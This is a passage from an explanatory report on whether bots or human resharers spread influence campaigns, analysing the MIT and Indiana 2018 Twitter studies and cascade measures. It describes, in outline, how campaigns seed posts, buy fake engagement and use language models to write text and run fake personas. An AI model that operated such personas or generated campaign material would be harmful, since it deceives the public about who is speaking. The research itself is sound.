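# Human Resharing and Automated Accounts in the Spread of Machine-Generated Influence Campaigns

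## What posting and relaying mean, and how a campaign reaches people

An influence campaign is a coordinated effort to shape opinion while hiding who is behind it. Governments run such campaigns, and so do firms that sell the service to clients. On social media, the campaigns use accounts that pass for ordinary people, some of which have long been run by software. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (Gorwa and Guilbeault, 2018) traces one of the first political cases to the 2010 special election in Massachusetts, where a small network of automated accounts smeared a candidate on Twitter. A year later in Russia, bots flooded the hashtags that activists were using to discuss the presidential election. Those early bots followed simple rules, such as replying whenever a keyword appeared. *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (2026) describes the development from those bots to language models,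 the software behind chatbots, whose replies are increasingly hard to tell from a person's.

A fake account with twelve followers can post all day and reach almost nobody unless the platform's software shows its posts to strangers or real people pass them on. Researchers have argued since 2018 about whether automated accounts or the people who share their material do more to spread it, and the argument is hard to follow without knowing what happens to a single post.

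### One post, from the order to the audience

In an invented example, a water company wants to stop a city from buying back its pipes. It pays a marketing firm to convince residents that the purchase will double their bills, and the firm gives the job to an operator, a person who runs a few dozen fake accounts.

The operator starts from instructions about theme and volume. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that a worker in Pakistan, in a campaign defending an alleged cult leader arrested in Argentina, asked ChatGPT for help with orders that required 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress updates. Software can also do some of this work. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) describes an "autopilot" mode in which AI picks a divisive issue and drafts the directive with little human help.

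The operator then asks a language model for forty short complaints about water bills, each in a different voice. OpenAI found a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, doing much the same. That user generated seven tweets from one prompt, and six of them appeared on X, each on a different account.

Then one of the fake accounts, for example "Dana", supposedly a nurse with two children, publishes the text. A worker pastes it in by hand, or a script logs in and posts it. This is a seed post, meaning a post that a campaign's own accounts publish before anyone outside the campaign has passed it on. Requests for such scripts are ordinary. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a team in China, probably contractors for provincial governments, that asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several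 platforms.

Within a minute or two, twenty of the firm's other accounts reshare Dana's post, and a few comment that their bills have gone up too. This is fake engagement, meaning likes, replies, views or reshares that a campaign's own accounts produce. The campaign for the alleged cult leader put most of its comments under articles it had also generated.

A firm that is short of accounts can buy engagement instead. In a test for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, bought engagement on non-political posts they had made themselves. They paid €252, about a quarter of a cent per item, for 17,553 comments, 37,814 likes, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views from 30,011 fake accounts on seven platforms. Four weeks later, 43% of the fake engagement was still there on X, 79% on Facebook and all of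 it on Bluesky.

Fake likes are worth buying because ranking software on most large platforms decides which posts each user sees, partly based on how others have reacted so far. X released the code behind its For You feed in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, discusses an earlier release. It explains that the first few minutes after posting strongly affect who sees a post later, because live data on reactions soon outweigh the software's initial guess. It is uncertain whether twenty fake reshares would be enough to change the ranking.

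Suppose the feed then shows Dana's post to Marek, a retired bus driver who has never heard of the marketing firm and is already annoyed about his bill. Marek reshares it (a retweet or a repost, depending on the platform). That makes him a relay, a person who passes on a post that someone else, human or machine, put out first. His reshare is also the campaign's breakout, the point at which real people outside its own accounts start spreading its material. Three of Marek's followers then reshare the post. One of them hosts a local radio show, and forty of her followers reshare it. Then two people who follow some of those forty reshare it too.

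A person gave the order, software wrote the text, either a person or software could have posted it, and software selected Marek as a viewer. From Marek onwards, people decide whether to share the post, although the feed still determines who sees it and can therefore share it.

### Measuring how far it went

A cascade is an original post and all the reshares that descend from it. The size of Dana's cascade is 67 accounts: Dana, the twenty-one that reshared directly (the firm's twenty and Marek), Marek's three followers, the radio host's forty, and the last two. Its depth is four, the number of reshares in the longest chain leading back to Dana. Its breadth is forty, the largest number of accounts at any one depth.

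These measures follow *The spread of true and false news online*, by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, which also uses a score called structural virality. The score is low when one account broadcasts to a crowd and high when a post passes through many generations of sharers. The paper also distinguishes cascades from rumours. If ten people each tweet the same claim and nobody retweets them, that is one rumour with ten cascades of size one. The distinction matters more when AI writes the posts, because forty reworded complaints from forty accounts start forty cascades, and someone who studies only Dana's cascade will miss the other thirty-nine.

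Depth is a less reliable measure than it looks. Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017), in *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, point out that Twitter's data linked every retweet to the original tweet and didn't record whose retweet the person had seen. In such data, Dana's cascade is a star, with 66 accounts all one step from the centre and Marek indistinguishable from the rest. Researchers have to infer the chain, usually from who follows whom and who shared when. Most cascades are shallow in any case. In an early Twitter data set described in *Modeling Morphology of Social Network Cascades* (2013), about 96% of cascades were one hop deep and the deepest was eleven.

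Reach is the number of people who see a post, and it can differ greatly between otherwise similar posts. Of the six Rybar tweets generated from a single prompt, the most viewed had over 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI attributed the gap more to follower counts than to the use of AI-generated text. Views are only a rough measure of reach, since one person can account for several and a bot can account for some. Replies add little reach. Shao and colleagues report that, at the time of their study, Twitter showed a retweet to all of the retweeter's followers but a reply only to the person addressed.

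### Kinds of account

An automated account, or social bot, is an account whose posting software controls wholly or largely. Plenty are harmless and post news or answer customers. The kinds that matter for influence campaigns differ in who writes and who acts:

| Kind of account | Who writes the text | Who or what decides to post, like or reshare | Whose identity it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple scheduled bot | A person in advance, or text copied from elsewhere | Software, by timetable or keyword | Often an invented person |
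| Part-automated account | Mostly its owner | The owner, with software for some tasks | Often a real person |
| Person paid to run false personas | The worker, now often with AI | The worker | An invented person |
| AI-run account | A language model | A language model, under an operator's instructions | An invented person |

People used to write the messages even when software posted them, an arrangement *Social Bots* (2017) studied as "hybrid bots". Partly automated accounts, sometimes called cyborgs, are often innocent. Kunst and colleagues cite an analysis of 3.1 million Twitter users in which the accounts that switched between bot-like and human-like behaviour typically belonged to genuine activists and public figures. Paid workers behind false personas are usually called trolls. Their best-known employer was the Internet Research Agency near St Petersburg. Gorwa and Guilbeault write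 that it allegedly housed hundreds of paid bloggers.

With AI-run accounts, the model does more than write. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts older bots that followed fixed scripts with newer ones that fit their replies to the context. In the clearest example, from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), a commercial operator used Claude to run more than 100 personas on X and Facebook, and the model determined whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a given post. *Digital yard signs*, a Clemson University report on the 2024 US election, documents a larger network of at least 686 AI-run accounts with over 130,000 posts.

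The categories in the table have no sharp boundaries. Researchers agree that a bot has some degree of automation, but *Exploring social bots* (2024) notes how hard it is to decide how much automation makes a person's account a bot. Two difficult cases show the limits of the definitions.

A resident who sincerely opposes the water purchase might ask a chatbot to put the argument well, then post the answer. Although a language model wrote every word, the account is still a person's, because the resident chose the opinion and posted it. In an AI-run account, a model produces the actions as well as the text. The post is also not part of a campaign, because nobody is hiding who is behind it.

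If the text instead comes from an app that the water company secretly directs, the campaign becomes what Kunst and colleagues call cyborg propaganda. Real, verified people post AI-written messages under hidden central direction, and each message is worded to sound like its sender. One platform they discuss, LogiVote, generates unique comments for users to post on their own accounts and has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. The resident in this version is not quite a relay, because somebody else wrote the words but nobody had posted them before. The resident's post starts a cascade, as a seed post does, and the friends who reshare it are the relays. The deception is that these people seem to have spoken up independently. They are all who they claim to be, so an investigator who sorted the accounts into humans and bots would find only humans.

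The other case that is hard to classify is the paid worker who pastes AI text into Dana's account. Under the definitions, Dana is then a false persona run by a person. Known campaigns often look like this from the outside. In August 2026 OpenAI described operators, very likely in Russia, who prompted ChatGPT for comments that then appeared on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn. If the worker hands the pasting over to a script, Dana becomes an automated account, and if a model also starts choosing what to reply to, Dana becomes an AI-run one. Readers would not notice the difference, and investigators might not either, since OpenAI could not confirm how the Rybar comments got from ChatGPT to the accounts that posted them. The cost does change, because a worker who pastes every post by hand can run only a limited number of accounts. Some recent research looks for suspicious coordination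 among accounts instead of trying to classify each one, as *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) describes.

### Posting, spreading and persuading

People who disagree about whether bots or humans "spread" propaganda are often answering different questions.

A campaign can post more than anyone else without achieving much. In a status update that OpenAI could not fully verify, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement wrote that their unit had made over 50,000 posts across more than 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts, or under 0.3%, got more than 300 shares or comments.

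Who causes most of the spread depends on what would have happened otherwise. Without Marek, the invented cascade stops at Dana and the twenty fake accounts and includes none of the 46 real people. The effect of the twenty fake reshares can't be determined from the record of who shared what, because it depends on whether the feed would have shown Marek the post without them. If it would have, the fake reshares contributed nothing, but if not, they brought in all 46 people, even though none of those people reshared from a fake account.

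It is even harder to tell whose posts change minds. A reshare is evidence that somebody thought a post worth passing on, possibly to mock it, and Marek already resented his bill before Dana came along. Persuasion might also happen without much sharing. In the operation that Anthropic exposed, no content went viral, but the operator wanted steady, long-term engagement, and the personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts. Reshare counts would make that operation look like a failure, but they wouldn't show whether it had changed anyone's opinion. Shao and colleagues concede that claims about fake news influencing elections are hard to prove.

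Two studies published in 2018 were caught in this confusion. In March, Vosoughi and colleagues at MIT compared the spread of true and false news on Twitter and asked whether bots accounted for the difference. In November, Shao and colleagues at Indiana University published a journal article on the role of bots in spreading articles from low-credibility sites. Bots could in principle contribute heavily to the volume of one kind of news without affecting the gap between the two kinds, but the headlines left out this distinction. The Register ran *Bots don't spread fake news on Twitter, people do, say MIT eggheads* (2018), and eight months later Science News ran *How Twitter bots get people to spread fake news*. Filippo Menczer, a co-author of the Indiana study, had already cautioned against underestimating bots in Mother Jones' *Twitter Users Spread Fake News Farther and Faster Than the Truth*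 (2018). Ruths (2019), in *The Misinformation Machine*, argued that papers like these often seem to conflict when they are complementary views of one larger process. Shao and colleagues likewise called their findings "not in contradiction" with the MIT work, because the MIT team had studied only stories that fact-checkers had examined and had not considered bots that reshare links humans posted first.

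## The view that people do most of the spreading

The case for this view rests mainly on the MIT study, which found that false news spread further than true news on Twitter, even after the researchers removed the bots from the data. Vosoughi and colleagues concluded that false news goes further "because humans, not robots, are more likely to spread it".

They also concluded that if people are the cause, platforms should try to change what people do, for instance by labelling dubious stories, and not put all their effort into hunting bots. "If it were just bots, we would need a technological solution," Sinan Aral, one of the three researchers, said in the MIT News article *Study: On Twitter, false news travels faster than true stories*. Twitter supported the research and gave the team access to its full archive. Deb Roy, another of the three, had been the company's chief media scientist from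 2013 to 2017.

### How the study worked

The team collected verdicts from six fact-checking organisations, including Snopes and PolitiFact, which agreed on 95 to 98% of the cases they shared. It then looked for replies to tweets that linked to one of those verdicts. If somebody answered a tweet about a miracle cure with a Snopes article, the team recorded the tweet, all its retweets and Snopes's verdict. It also searched the archive for the same images, links and wording, and added other tweets making the same claim.

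The paper's dataset contains about 126,000 cascades, which spread 2,448 rumours and involved some 3 million people. Roughly 82,600 cascades were false, 24,400 were true and the rest were mixed. The paper gives the period as 2006 to 2017, though the earliest cascade dates from October 2008 and the latest from December 2016. The team counted any claim as "news", whoever made it, and did not judge intent. The dataset therefore includes urban legends and honest mistakes alongside any claims that influence campaigns planted, and it doesn't show how much of the material was planted.

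Most of the cascades were never retweeted. When DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024) reused the data in *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*, they had to exclude 84,221 cascades for this reason. False cascades were more likely than true ones to get at least one retweet (39% against 25%), according to the counts in the MIT supplement.

True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000. The paper uses "reached" for people who posted or retweeted a story, not for everyone who saw it. The largest false cascade had 46,895 people and the largest true one had 1,649. True stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people and about twenty times as long to reach a depth of ten. These often-quoted multiples describe very unusual posts. Since no true cascade had more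 than 1,649 people, only the few largest can have counted towards the comparison at 1,500.

False political news did best of all. It got to 20,000 people nearly three times as fast as other false news got to 10,000.

The people who spread false news had fewer followers, followed fewer accounts, were less active and less often verified, and had joined Twitter more recently than those who spread true news, so better connections don't explain its spread.

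### What "70% more likely" means

The study's best-known number is that false news was 70% more likely to be retweeted. It comes from a logistic regression, a model that estimates how several factors together change the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. The outcome here was whether a retweet happened, across 3.7 million occasions when one could have. In simplified form the model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁F + terms for the account,

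where p is the probability of a retweet and F is 1 if the rumour is false and 0 otherwise. The account terms cover followers, accounts followed, account age, activity and verified status. The estimate for β₁ was 0.535, and raising e to that power gives 1.71.

That 1.71 is an odds ratio, so it multiplies the odds of a retweet (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) rather than the probability. When retweets are rare, the distinction hardly matters, because a 1% chance becomes a 1.7% chance. If half of all occasions led to a retweet, the same ratio would raise the chance from 50% to 63%, an increase of only about a quarter.

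The main text compares false news with "the truth", but the supplement shows that the comparison group combined true and mixed rumours. Verified status, with an odds ratio of 4.16, was also a stronger factor in the model than falsehood.

### The novelty explanation

According to the MIT team, people prefer to pass on falsehoods because false news is more novel, and people like to share what their friends haven't heard yet.

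To test this, the team took 4,769 users who had retweeted a rumour and sampled about 25,000 tweets that accounts they followed had posted in the 60 days before the retweet. The team used a topic model, software that groups words into themes, to describe every tweet as a mixture of 200 topics. They then measured how much each rumour's mixture differed from that of the user's recent feed. One of the three measures, 1 minus the cosine similarity, is zero when the mixtures match and one when they share no topics. On all three measures, false rumours differed more from the feed than true ones did.

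This evidence is weaker than it sounds because everyone in the sample had retweeted the rumour. Without a comparison group of people who saw an equally unfamiliar rumour and didn't share it, the test can't show that novelty made anyone share. The test also measured novelty by topic, which is a poor proxy. A twenty-year-old hoax about sharks would count as very novel for a user whose feed is all football.

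The team tried to fill part of the gap by looking at the emotional words in replies. Replies to false rumours expressed more surprise and disgust, and replies to true ones more sadness, anticipation, joy and trust. But people who reply aren't necessarily people who retweet, and replies to false rumours also contained 13% more words of dissent, so some of the surprise may have come from people who didn't believe the story. The team wrote in *The spread of true and false news online* that they "cannot claim that novelty causes retweets". Other researchers used the same data to argue for a different explanation in *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors*. The finding that false news spread further doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

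### What happened when the bots came out

The published results exclude every account that a bot detector called BotOrNot scored at 0.5 or above on a scale from 0 to 1. Filippo Menczer, a co-author of the Indiana study, helped build the detector. It flagged 13.2% of accounts overall, 14% of those in false cascades and 10% of those in true ones. In the supplement, which descriptions of the study seldom mention, the team put the flagged accounts back to see how they affected the results.

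Removing bots made a considerable difference, lowering the measured size of cascades by about 26%, depth by 21% and structural virality by 9%. When the researchers also removed every cascade that a bot had started, including the human retweets, size fell by about 42%.

The percentages are falls in the average logarithm of cascade size, so the 26% figure does not mean that bots accounted for 26% of the people reached. The team used logarithms because a few cascades are enormous and most are tiny. If nine cascades have one person each and a tenth has 10,000, the average logarithm (to base 10) is 0.4. If removing bots shrinks the big cascade to 1,000 people, the average falls to 0.3, a drop of 25%, although about 90% of the people have gone. With other cascades, the percentage could overstate the loss of people.

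The team's conclusion was that bots had sped up true and false news about equally and so couldn't explain the difference between them. In percentage terms, "about equally" is fair: the fall in size was 26% for false news and 24% for true. But equal percentage cuts also narrow the gap between the two averages, and the gap is the thing to be explained. The supplement's figures for size make it possible to see by how much:

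| What the team removed | False news, mean of logged size | True news, mean of logged size | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.419 | 0.246 | 0.173 |
| Accounts scoring 0.5 or more (13.2% of accounts) | 0.313 | 0.186 | 0.127 |
| The same accounts and all cascades they started | 0.237 | 0.147 | 0.090 |
| Accounts scoring 0.4 or more (27%) | 0.174 | 0.137 | 0.037 |
| Accounts scoring 0.3 or more (54%) | 0.139 | 0.117 | 0.022 |
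| Accounts that a second detector flagged (11.1%) | 0.295 | 0.155 | 0.140 |

False news still spreads more than true news in every row, as it should if the view is right. About three-quarters of the gap remains at the setting the detector's makers recommend. With the second detector, about four-fifths remains, and removing bots cut true news by more than false news (37% against 30%). Deleting the bot-started cascades as well leaves only about half of the gap, but that step also removes people's retweets.

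The gap nearly closes in the rows for 0.4 and 0.3. However, a setting that labels 54% of accounts as bots must also be removing many people, so the smaller gap at that setting is weak evidence against the view.

None of this shows that the bots' contribution was small. If bots boost two kinds of content equally, they don't explain why one spreads further than the other, but they may still add a lot to the spread of both. The Indiana study was about something closer to total spread.

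### Would other false news behave the same way?

Critics have mostly objected to the sample. On the day the paper appeared in print, Poynter (2018) criticized headlines from the BBC, Reuters and others about "false news" in general, because the data covered only news that fact-checkers had examined. Marginal Revolution's *Does fake news spread faster on Twitter?* (2018) added that the paper doesn't establish how much fake news there is compared with real news. The sample included a true story only if somebody had doubted it, which left out most ordinary reporting, such as football results. Altay, Berriche and Acerbi go further and list the idea that falsehoods spread faster than the truth among six misconceptions about misinformation, because the result depends on how researchers define the term.

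The MIT team had anticipated some of this criticism and built a second sample. Its software picked out stories spreading on Twitter between June and December 2016, and three students, working separately, researched the ones that no fact-checking organisation had covered. That gave 169 rumours and 13,240 cascades. False news again spread more often, with 27% of false cascades getting at least one retweet, compared with 16% of true ones. The second sample addresses the suspicion that fact-checkers' choices created the result well, but it addresses Poynter's criticism less well, because the students were still judging rumours and the team conceded that the sample might miss stories that never spread.

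Choosing posts differently can reverse the result. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2022), in *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter*, used 15,256 tweets that volunteers had assessed in the pilot of Birdwatch, now called Community Notes. Those they rated misleading got about 37% fewer retweets than the others, after the analysis controlled for the author's followers and verified status. The notes can't have caused much of this difference, since hardly anyone outside the pilot could see them.

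The volunteers had picked very different posts. About 49% of the accounts that posted them were verified, compared with 2% in the MIT data, and they had around forty times as many followers. The volunteers also marked only 872 tweets as not misleading, and people who vouch for a tweet may well choose a prominent one. Manipulated media and satire were exceptions, getting more retweets than the accurate posts. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found the same overall pattern after the scheme had expanded. Drolsbach and Pröllochs don't claim that their sample represents misinformation any better than the MIT one.

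Findings from studies that start from publishers or single countries are just as uneven. *Topology comparison of Twitter diffusion networks effectively reveals misleading information* found that misleading articles spread more deeply and broadly than mainstream news but had a smaller audience overall. *Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks* found that fake stories during the 2017 French election got 27 shares each on average, while articles debunking them got 7. Yet the fake stories were shared only 4,888 times in 60 million tweets, or about once in every 12,000.

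The evidence conflicts on whether false content spreads faster than true content. *A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023) found that in reply chains in Chile, false content took two hours to reach a size that true content took six hours to reach. *Network Inference from a Mixture of Diffusion Models for Fake News Mitigation* (2020), using two other Twitter data sets, found longer average delays between posts in fake cascades than in true ones.

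The 2018 result looks solid for contested claims, most of them from fairly small accounts, on the Twitter of that period, but it isn't a general rule about how false claims spread.

### Bigger cascades, or a different kind of cascade?

Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, argued that "farther, faster, deeper, and more broadly" is close to being one finding rather than four. A story that many people share has to spread broadly, deeply, or both, so if false cascades are bigger, they will tend to be deeper and broader as well.

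They therefore compared false and true cascades of the same size in the MIT data, and the differences in shape almost disappeared. When they did the same with petitions, videos, pictures and news, the differences between those remained, so the method does not simply remove all differences.

The remaining explanation is that false news was more infectious. Infectiousness can be expressed as the reshare rate, r, the average number of further human reshares that each share of a post produces. In the simplest model, as long as r is below 1, a single post leads to 1/(1 − r) shares on average, counting the original. That makes 5 shares at r = 0.8 and 10 at r = 0.9, so a slightly greater willingness to share can double the average size of a cascade without any special route through the network. Juul's *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?* shows why the shapes would then match. In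 two standard models of contagion, infectiousness changes how likely a large cascade is, but not which shapes are likely among cascades of a given size.

Juul and Ugander reproduced the difference in size that the MIT study had found, but many people took their work for a refutation. In 2022 a writer for *Science* reported that the MIT study had been proved wrong, and the journalist Daniel Engber repeated the claim before learning that it was false, as he admitted in *I Shared Fake News About a Fake-News Study* (2022). *Science* issued a correction. Juul told Engber that audiences draw the same false inference "almost every time" he presents the work. Juul and Ugander's result fits well with the view that people do the spreading, because it attributes the whole difference to how readily one person passes a story to the next. In Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?*, Ugander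 concluded that restraining big accounts or flagging long chains would slow true news just as much, so platforms should work on person-to-person transmission.

The size of a cascade is also more reliable than its shape, because counting the accounts doesn't require knowing who retweeted whom. The MIT team had to infer those links, and it assumed that nobody retweets an account they don't follow. DeVerna and colleagues rebuilt the same cascades under other reasonable assumptions. For cascades of more than about 100 accounts, two reconstructions typically shared less than a fifth of their links, and depth and breadth changed with the method. The claim about reaching a depth of ten 20 times faster depends on those links.

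### People choose from what the feed shows them

Twitter didn't make its ranked feed the default for everyone until 2016, so ranking can't account for much of what the MIT team saw in earlier years. Ranking might matter a good deal on X today. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, rebuilt X's ranking system from the code it published in 2023 and ran it in a simulation based on posts about the 2024 US election.

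The system predicts how likely a user is to react to a post in various ways, multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results. A reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1 and a like 0.5. Because the score is a sum, enough expected likes and retweets can offset a lack of expected replies. This helps posts linking to low-credibility sites, for which replies made up 33% of engagement, compared with 46% for high-credibility posts with the same total engagement.

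In the simulation, changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage and sometimes increased it. Holding back posts until the system predicted they would draw replies or quotes worked much better. Low-credibility posts didn't necessarily get more engagement overall, so the result doesn't simply repeat the 2018 finding. But it makes human resharing a less complete explanation of the spread, because the software chooses what users see partly by predicting what they will reshare.

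The preference for falsehood, where it exists, also seems to be specific to people. *MOSAIC* (2025) simulated a social network whose users were language models, and factual news got more engagement than misinformation even without fact-checking. The paper suggests that safety training may be one reason. Such simulated users are therefore a poor substitute for people in a test of the MIT result. Their behavior is also weak evidence about a real campaign, because its operator can instruct AI-run accounts to share the false story.

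## The view that automated accounts set off the spreading

People may do most of the resharing but still depend on bots to start a story spreading. This was true of Marek if the twenty fake reshares caused Dana's post to appear in his feed.

Shao and colleagues made the fullest case for this view, using Twitter data from the months around the 2016 US election. They concluded that bots expose people to low-credibility articles and induce people to share them. They therefore suggested finding and curbing the bots, a more technical remedy than the MIT team's.

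The Indiana team selected articles by publisher rather than judging each story. It collected the 389,569 articles that 120 websites published between mid-May 2016 and the end of March 2017. News and fact-checking organisations had listed these websites as regular sources of false or misleading material. The team also collected all 13.6 million public tweets that linked to these articles. For comparison, it gathered 15,053 articles from fact-checking sites and the 1.1 million tweets that linked to them.

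A publisher's reputation is a crude guide to any single article, and the list included satire sites such as The Onion. But when the team checked two random samples of 50 articles, it could verify fewer than 15%. The main results also held when the team kept only the 65 sites that at least three organisations had listed.

### A few accounts with many tweets

The team drew 1,000 accounts at random from those that had shared at least one of the articles. Of these, 85 were no longer open to inspection because they had gone private or disappeared. It ran the other 915 through Botometer, the detector that the MIT team had used under its older name, and treated a score above 0.5 as a likely bot. How far anyone should trust such scores is a matter of dispute. Shao and colleagues give the counts in their supplement:

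| What the sampled accounts shared | All 915 accounts | The 54 likely bots | Bots' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets linking to low-credibility articles | 11,656 | 3,587 | 31% |
| Different low-credibility articles | 7,726 | 2,608 | 34% |
| Tweets linking to fact-checks | 598 | 4 | 0.7% |

About 6% of the accounts were likely bots, and they posted 31% of the tweets, roughly 66 each compared with 9 for each of the other accounts. Only 54 accounts posted that 31%, so a few very active ones could change the share considerably. The 6% may be too low, because Twitter had suspended some of the 85 missing accounts and it often suspends bots.

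The team also scored 961 of the 1,000 accounts that had shared the most low-credibility links. Botometer flagged a third of them, over five times the rate in the random sample. Some accounts had posted the same article hundreds or thousands of times. The more tweets an article had, the larger the share that came from a small group of accounts. If popular articles were simply reaching more people, one would expect that share to fall.

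To check whether Botometer mistakes very active people for bots, the team tested about 11,000 other accounts and found no correlation between an account's activity and its score. Still, two-thirds of the heaviest sharers were not flagged, so bots were far from the only heavy sharers.

To argue that bots set off the spreading, the team also needed evidence about when they posted, whom they addressed and how people responded.

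### The first seconds

To study timing, the team took the 1,000 most viral low-credibility articles and a sample of 60,000 accounts that had shared them, and followed each article for an hour after it first appeared on Twitter. Likely bots were more common among the accounts that shared in the first few seconds than among those that shared later. The team conjectured that this early burst shows an article to many users, making it more likely to go viral.

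The conjecture is plausible, but the timing of bots' tweets is weak evidence for it. A script that watches a website can tweet any new article before a person has read the headline, so bots would post many of the earliest tweets even if they had no effect on its spread.

The choice of articles is a bigger problem. All 1,000 had gone viral, so nobody can tell from them alone whether early bots helped them spread. Answering that also requires knowing how often articles with early bots failed to spread. Most of the 389,569 articles went largely unnoticed, and bots may have tweeted many of those just as promptly.

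### Mentions of famous users

Bots also targeted people with large followings. One account posted 19 tweets that mentioned @realDonaldTrump and linked to the same Infowars article, which claimed that illegal immigrants had cast three million votes in the election. Twitter users shared the article over 18,000 times. More generally, among accounts that linked to the 1,000 most viral articles, those with the highest bot scores mentioned users with more followers than other accounts did.

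The likely aim was to get a famous user to reshare the link to an audience that no bot could reach. Shao and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation. Their data show whom the bots mentioned, but not whether the mentions worked. The 18,000 shares might have happened without those 19 tweets.

The team also looked for geographic targeting. Bots disproportionately gave their location as Montana, Maine or Wisconsin, but showed no sign of favouring swing states in general.

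### Human sharing that outgrows bot sharing

The most interesting evidence comes from comparing articles. For each article, the team counted the tweets by likely bots and likely humans. An article with twice as many bot tweets as another tended to have more than twice as many human tweets.

Lou, Flammini and Menczer (2019), in *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas*, an early draft of a simulation study, wrote the relationship as

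V_h = V_b^η,

where V_h is the number of human tweets about an article, V_b is the number of bot tweets and η is above 1. Suppose η were 1.2. An article with 10 bot tweets would then have about 16 human ones, and an article with 100 bot tweets would have about 250. Ten times the bot activity would go with sixteen times the human activity. For fact-checking articles η was 1, so human and bot tweets grew in step.

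Shao and colleagues read this as amplification, with each bit of bot activity tending to trigger a disproportionate amount of human sharing. But the curve would look the same if the story's popularity drove both numbers. The supply of bots is limited, while more and more people can share a story they love, so human shares would grow faster than bot shares. Consistent with this explanation, the supplement shows that the proportion of tweets posted by bots falls as low-credibility articles get more popular.

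Popular fact-checks didn't show the same pattern, which partly answers this objection. The answer is incomplete because the likely bots in the sample of 915 accounts posted only 4 tweets linking to fact-checks.

Lou and colleagues also reproduced the faster human growth in a simulated network where bots caused people to share. The pattern is therefore compatible with amplification, but each simulated person in that run had an even chance of following any given bot, which is far more contact with bots than most people have.

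### Who passed on the bots' posts

The finding that matters most for the dispute is that people did most of the retweeting, and they retweeted likely bots almost as much as they retweeted other people. The team sorted retweets by who had posted the link and who had retweeted it. The result held whether the team drew the line between people and bots at a score of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6.

On this evidence, bots and people can both spread the same link, with a bot posting it first and a person resharing it. The first view is right that humans do most of the resharing, but in the Indiana study, a large part of what they reshared came from accounts that were probably automated.

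Shao and colleagues infer that people collectively do not discriminate between low-credibility content from bots and from humans. A preprint had gone further and suggested that people are unable to. Even the milder claim goes somewhat beyond the data. The team counted retweets but did not know how many people had seen the posts, so it could not work out how likely a person was to share a post from either kind of account. The data do not include people who recognised a bot and scrolled past.

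### Removing accounts one at a time

The team then asked how much of the spread would disappear without particular accounts. It built a network from retweets of low-credibility articles between 16 May and 7 November 2016, the day before the election. The network had 227,363 accounts and 816,453 links, each weighted by how often one account had retweeted the other.

The test worked by deletion. The team removed one account together with all its links, counted how many retweets and how many different articles were left, and then removed the next. It did this in several orders, to see which kind of account the network could least do without:

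- When it started with the accounts that others had retweeted most, the spread fell fastest. These influential accounts were unlikely to be bots.
- When it started with the accounts most likely to be bots, the number of articles fell faster than under any other order except influence. The number of retweets also fell well, once about 10% of accounts (some 23,000) had gone.
- When it started with the accounts that did the most retweeting, the number of articles fell less efficiently.

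The result only partly supports the view that bots set off the spreading. Likely bots clearly mattered to the network, and the team wrote that removing a small percentage of accounts could "virtually" eliminate the links. But the accounts that mattered most probably belonged to people. Bots might have first brought those people the articles, as the mentions of famous users suggest, but the deletion test can't establish that.

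It also assumes that nothing else changes when an account disappears. If a bot tweeted an article and 500 people retweeted that tweet, deleting the bot removes all 500 retweets, including those of people who would have found the article elsewhere. This makes the bot look more important than it was.

The opposite error occurs when a bot is in the middle of a chain. Suppose a woman tweets an article, a bot retweets her, and a man who follows only the bot retweets it. Twitter's data recorded the man as retweeting the woman. Deleting the bot from the data therefore removes one retweet and leaves the man's in place, although he would not have seen the article without the bot. Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*, warn that studies which don't reconstruct the chains may underestimate this kind of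 amplification, even if they remove every chain that a fake account started. The warning is fair, but it doesn't establish that the hidden effect was large. The data would look the same if the man had followed both the woman and the bot, in which case he might have seen the article anyway.

### How general was the pattern?

Research on other topics has not always found bots so prominent. *One Year of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter* compared daily average bot scores and found a median of 0.25 for tweets linking to low-credibility sources and 0.22 for vaccine tweets in general. The difference was statistically significant but small, and bot activity showed no notable trend over time. *Measuring user engagement with low credibility media sources* notes that results depend strongly on the case, and that some researchers found many bots but only a limited effect on the conversation.

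Shao and colleagues said it would be important to find out whether bot manipulation is concentrated around major elections. Their 31% figure is for links to 120 mostly American websites during one unusually heated campaign.

### An experiment with 39 bots

Observing existing bots does not show whether they cause people to share or only appear where people are sharing anyway. Researchers can test this by running bots themselves.

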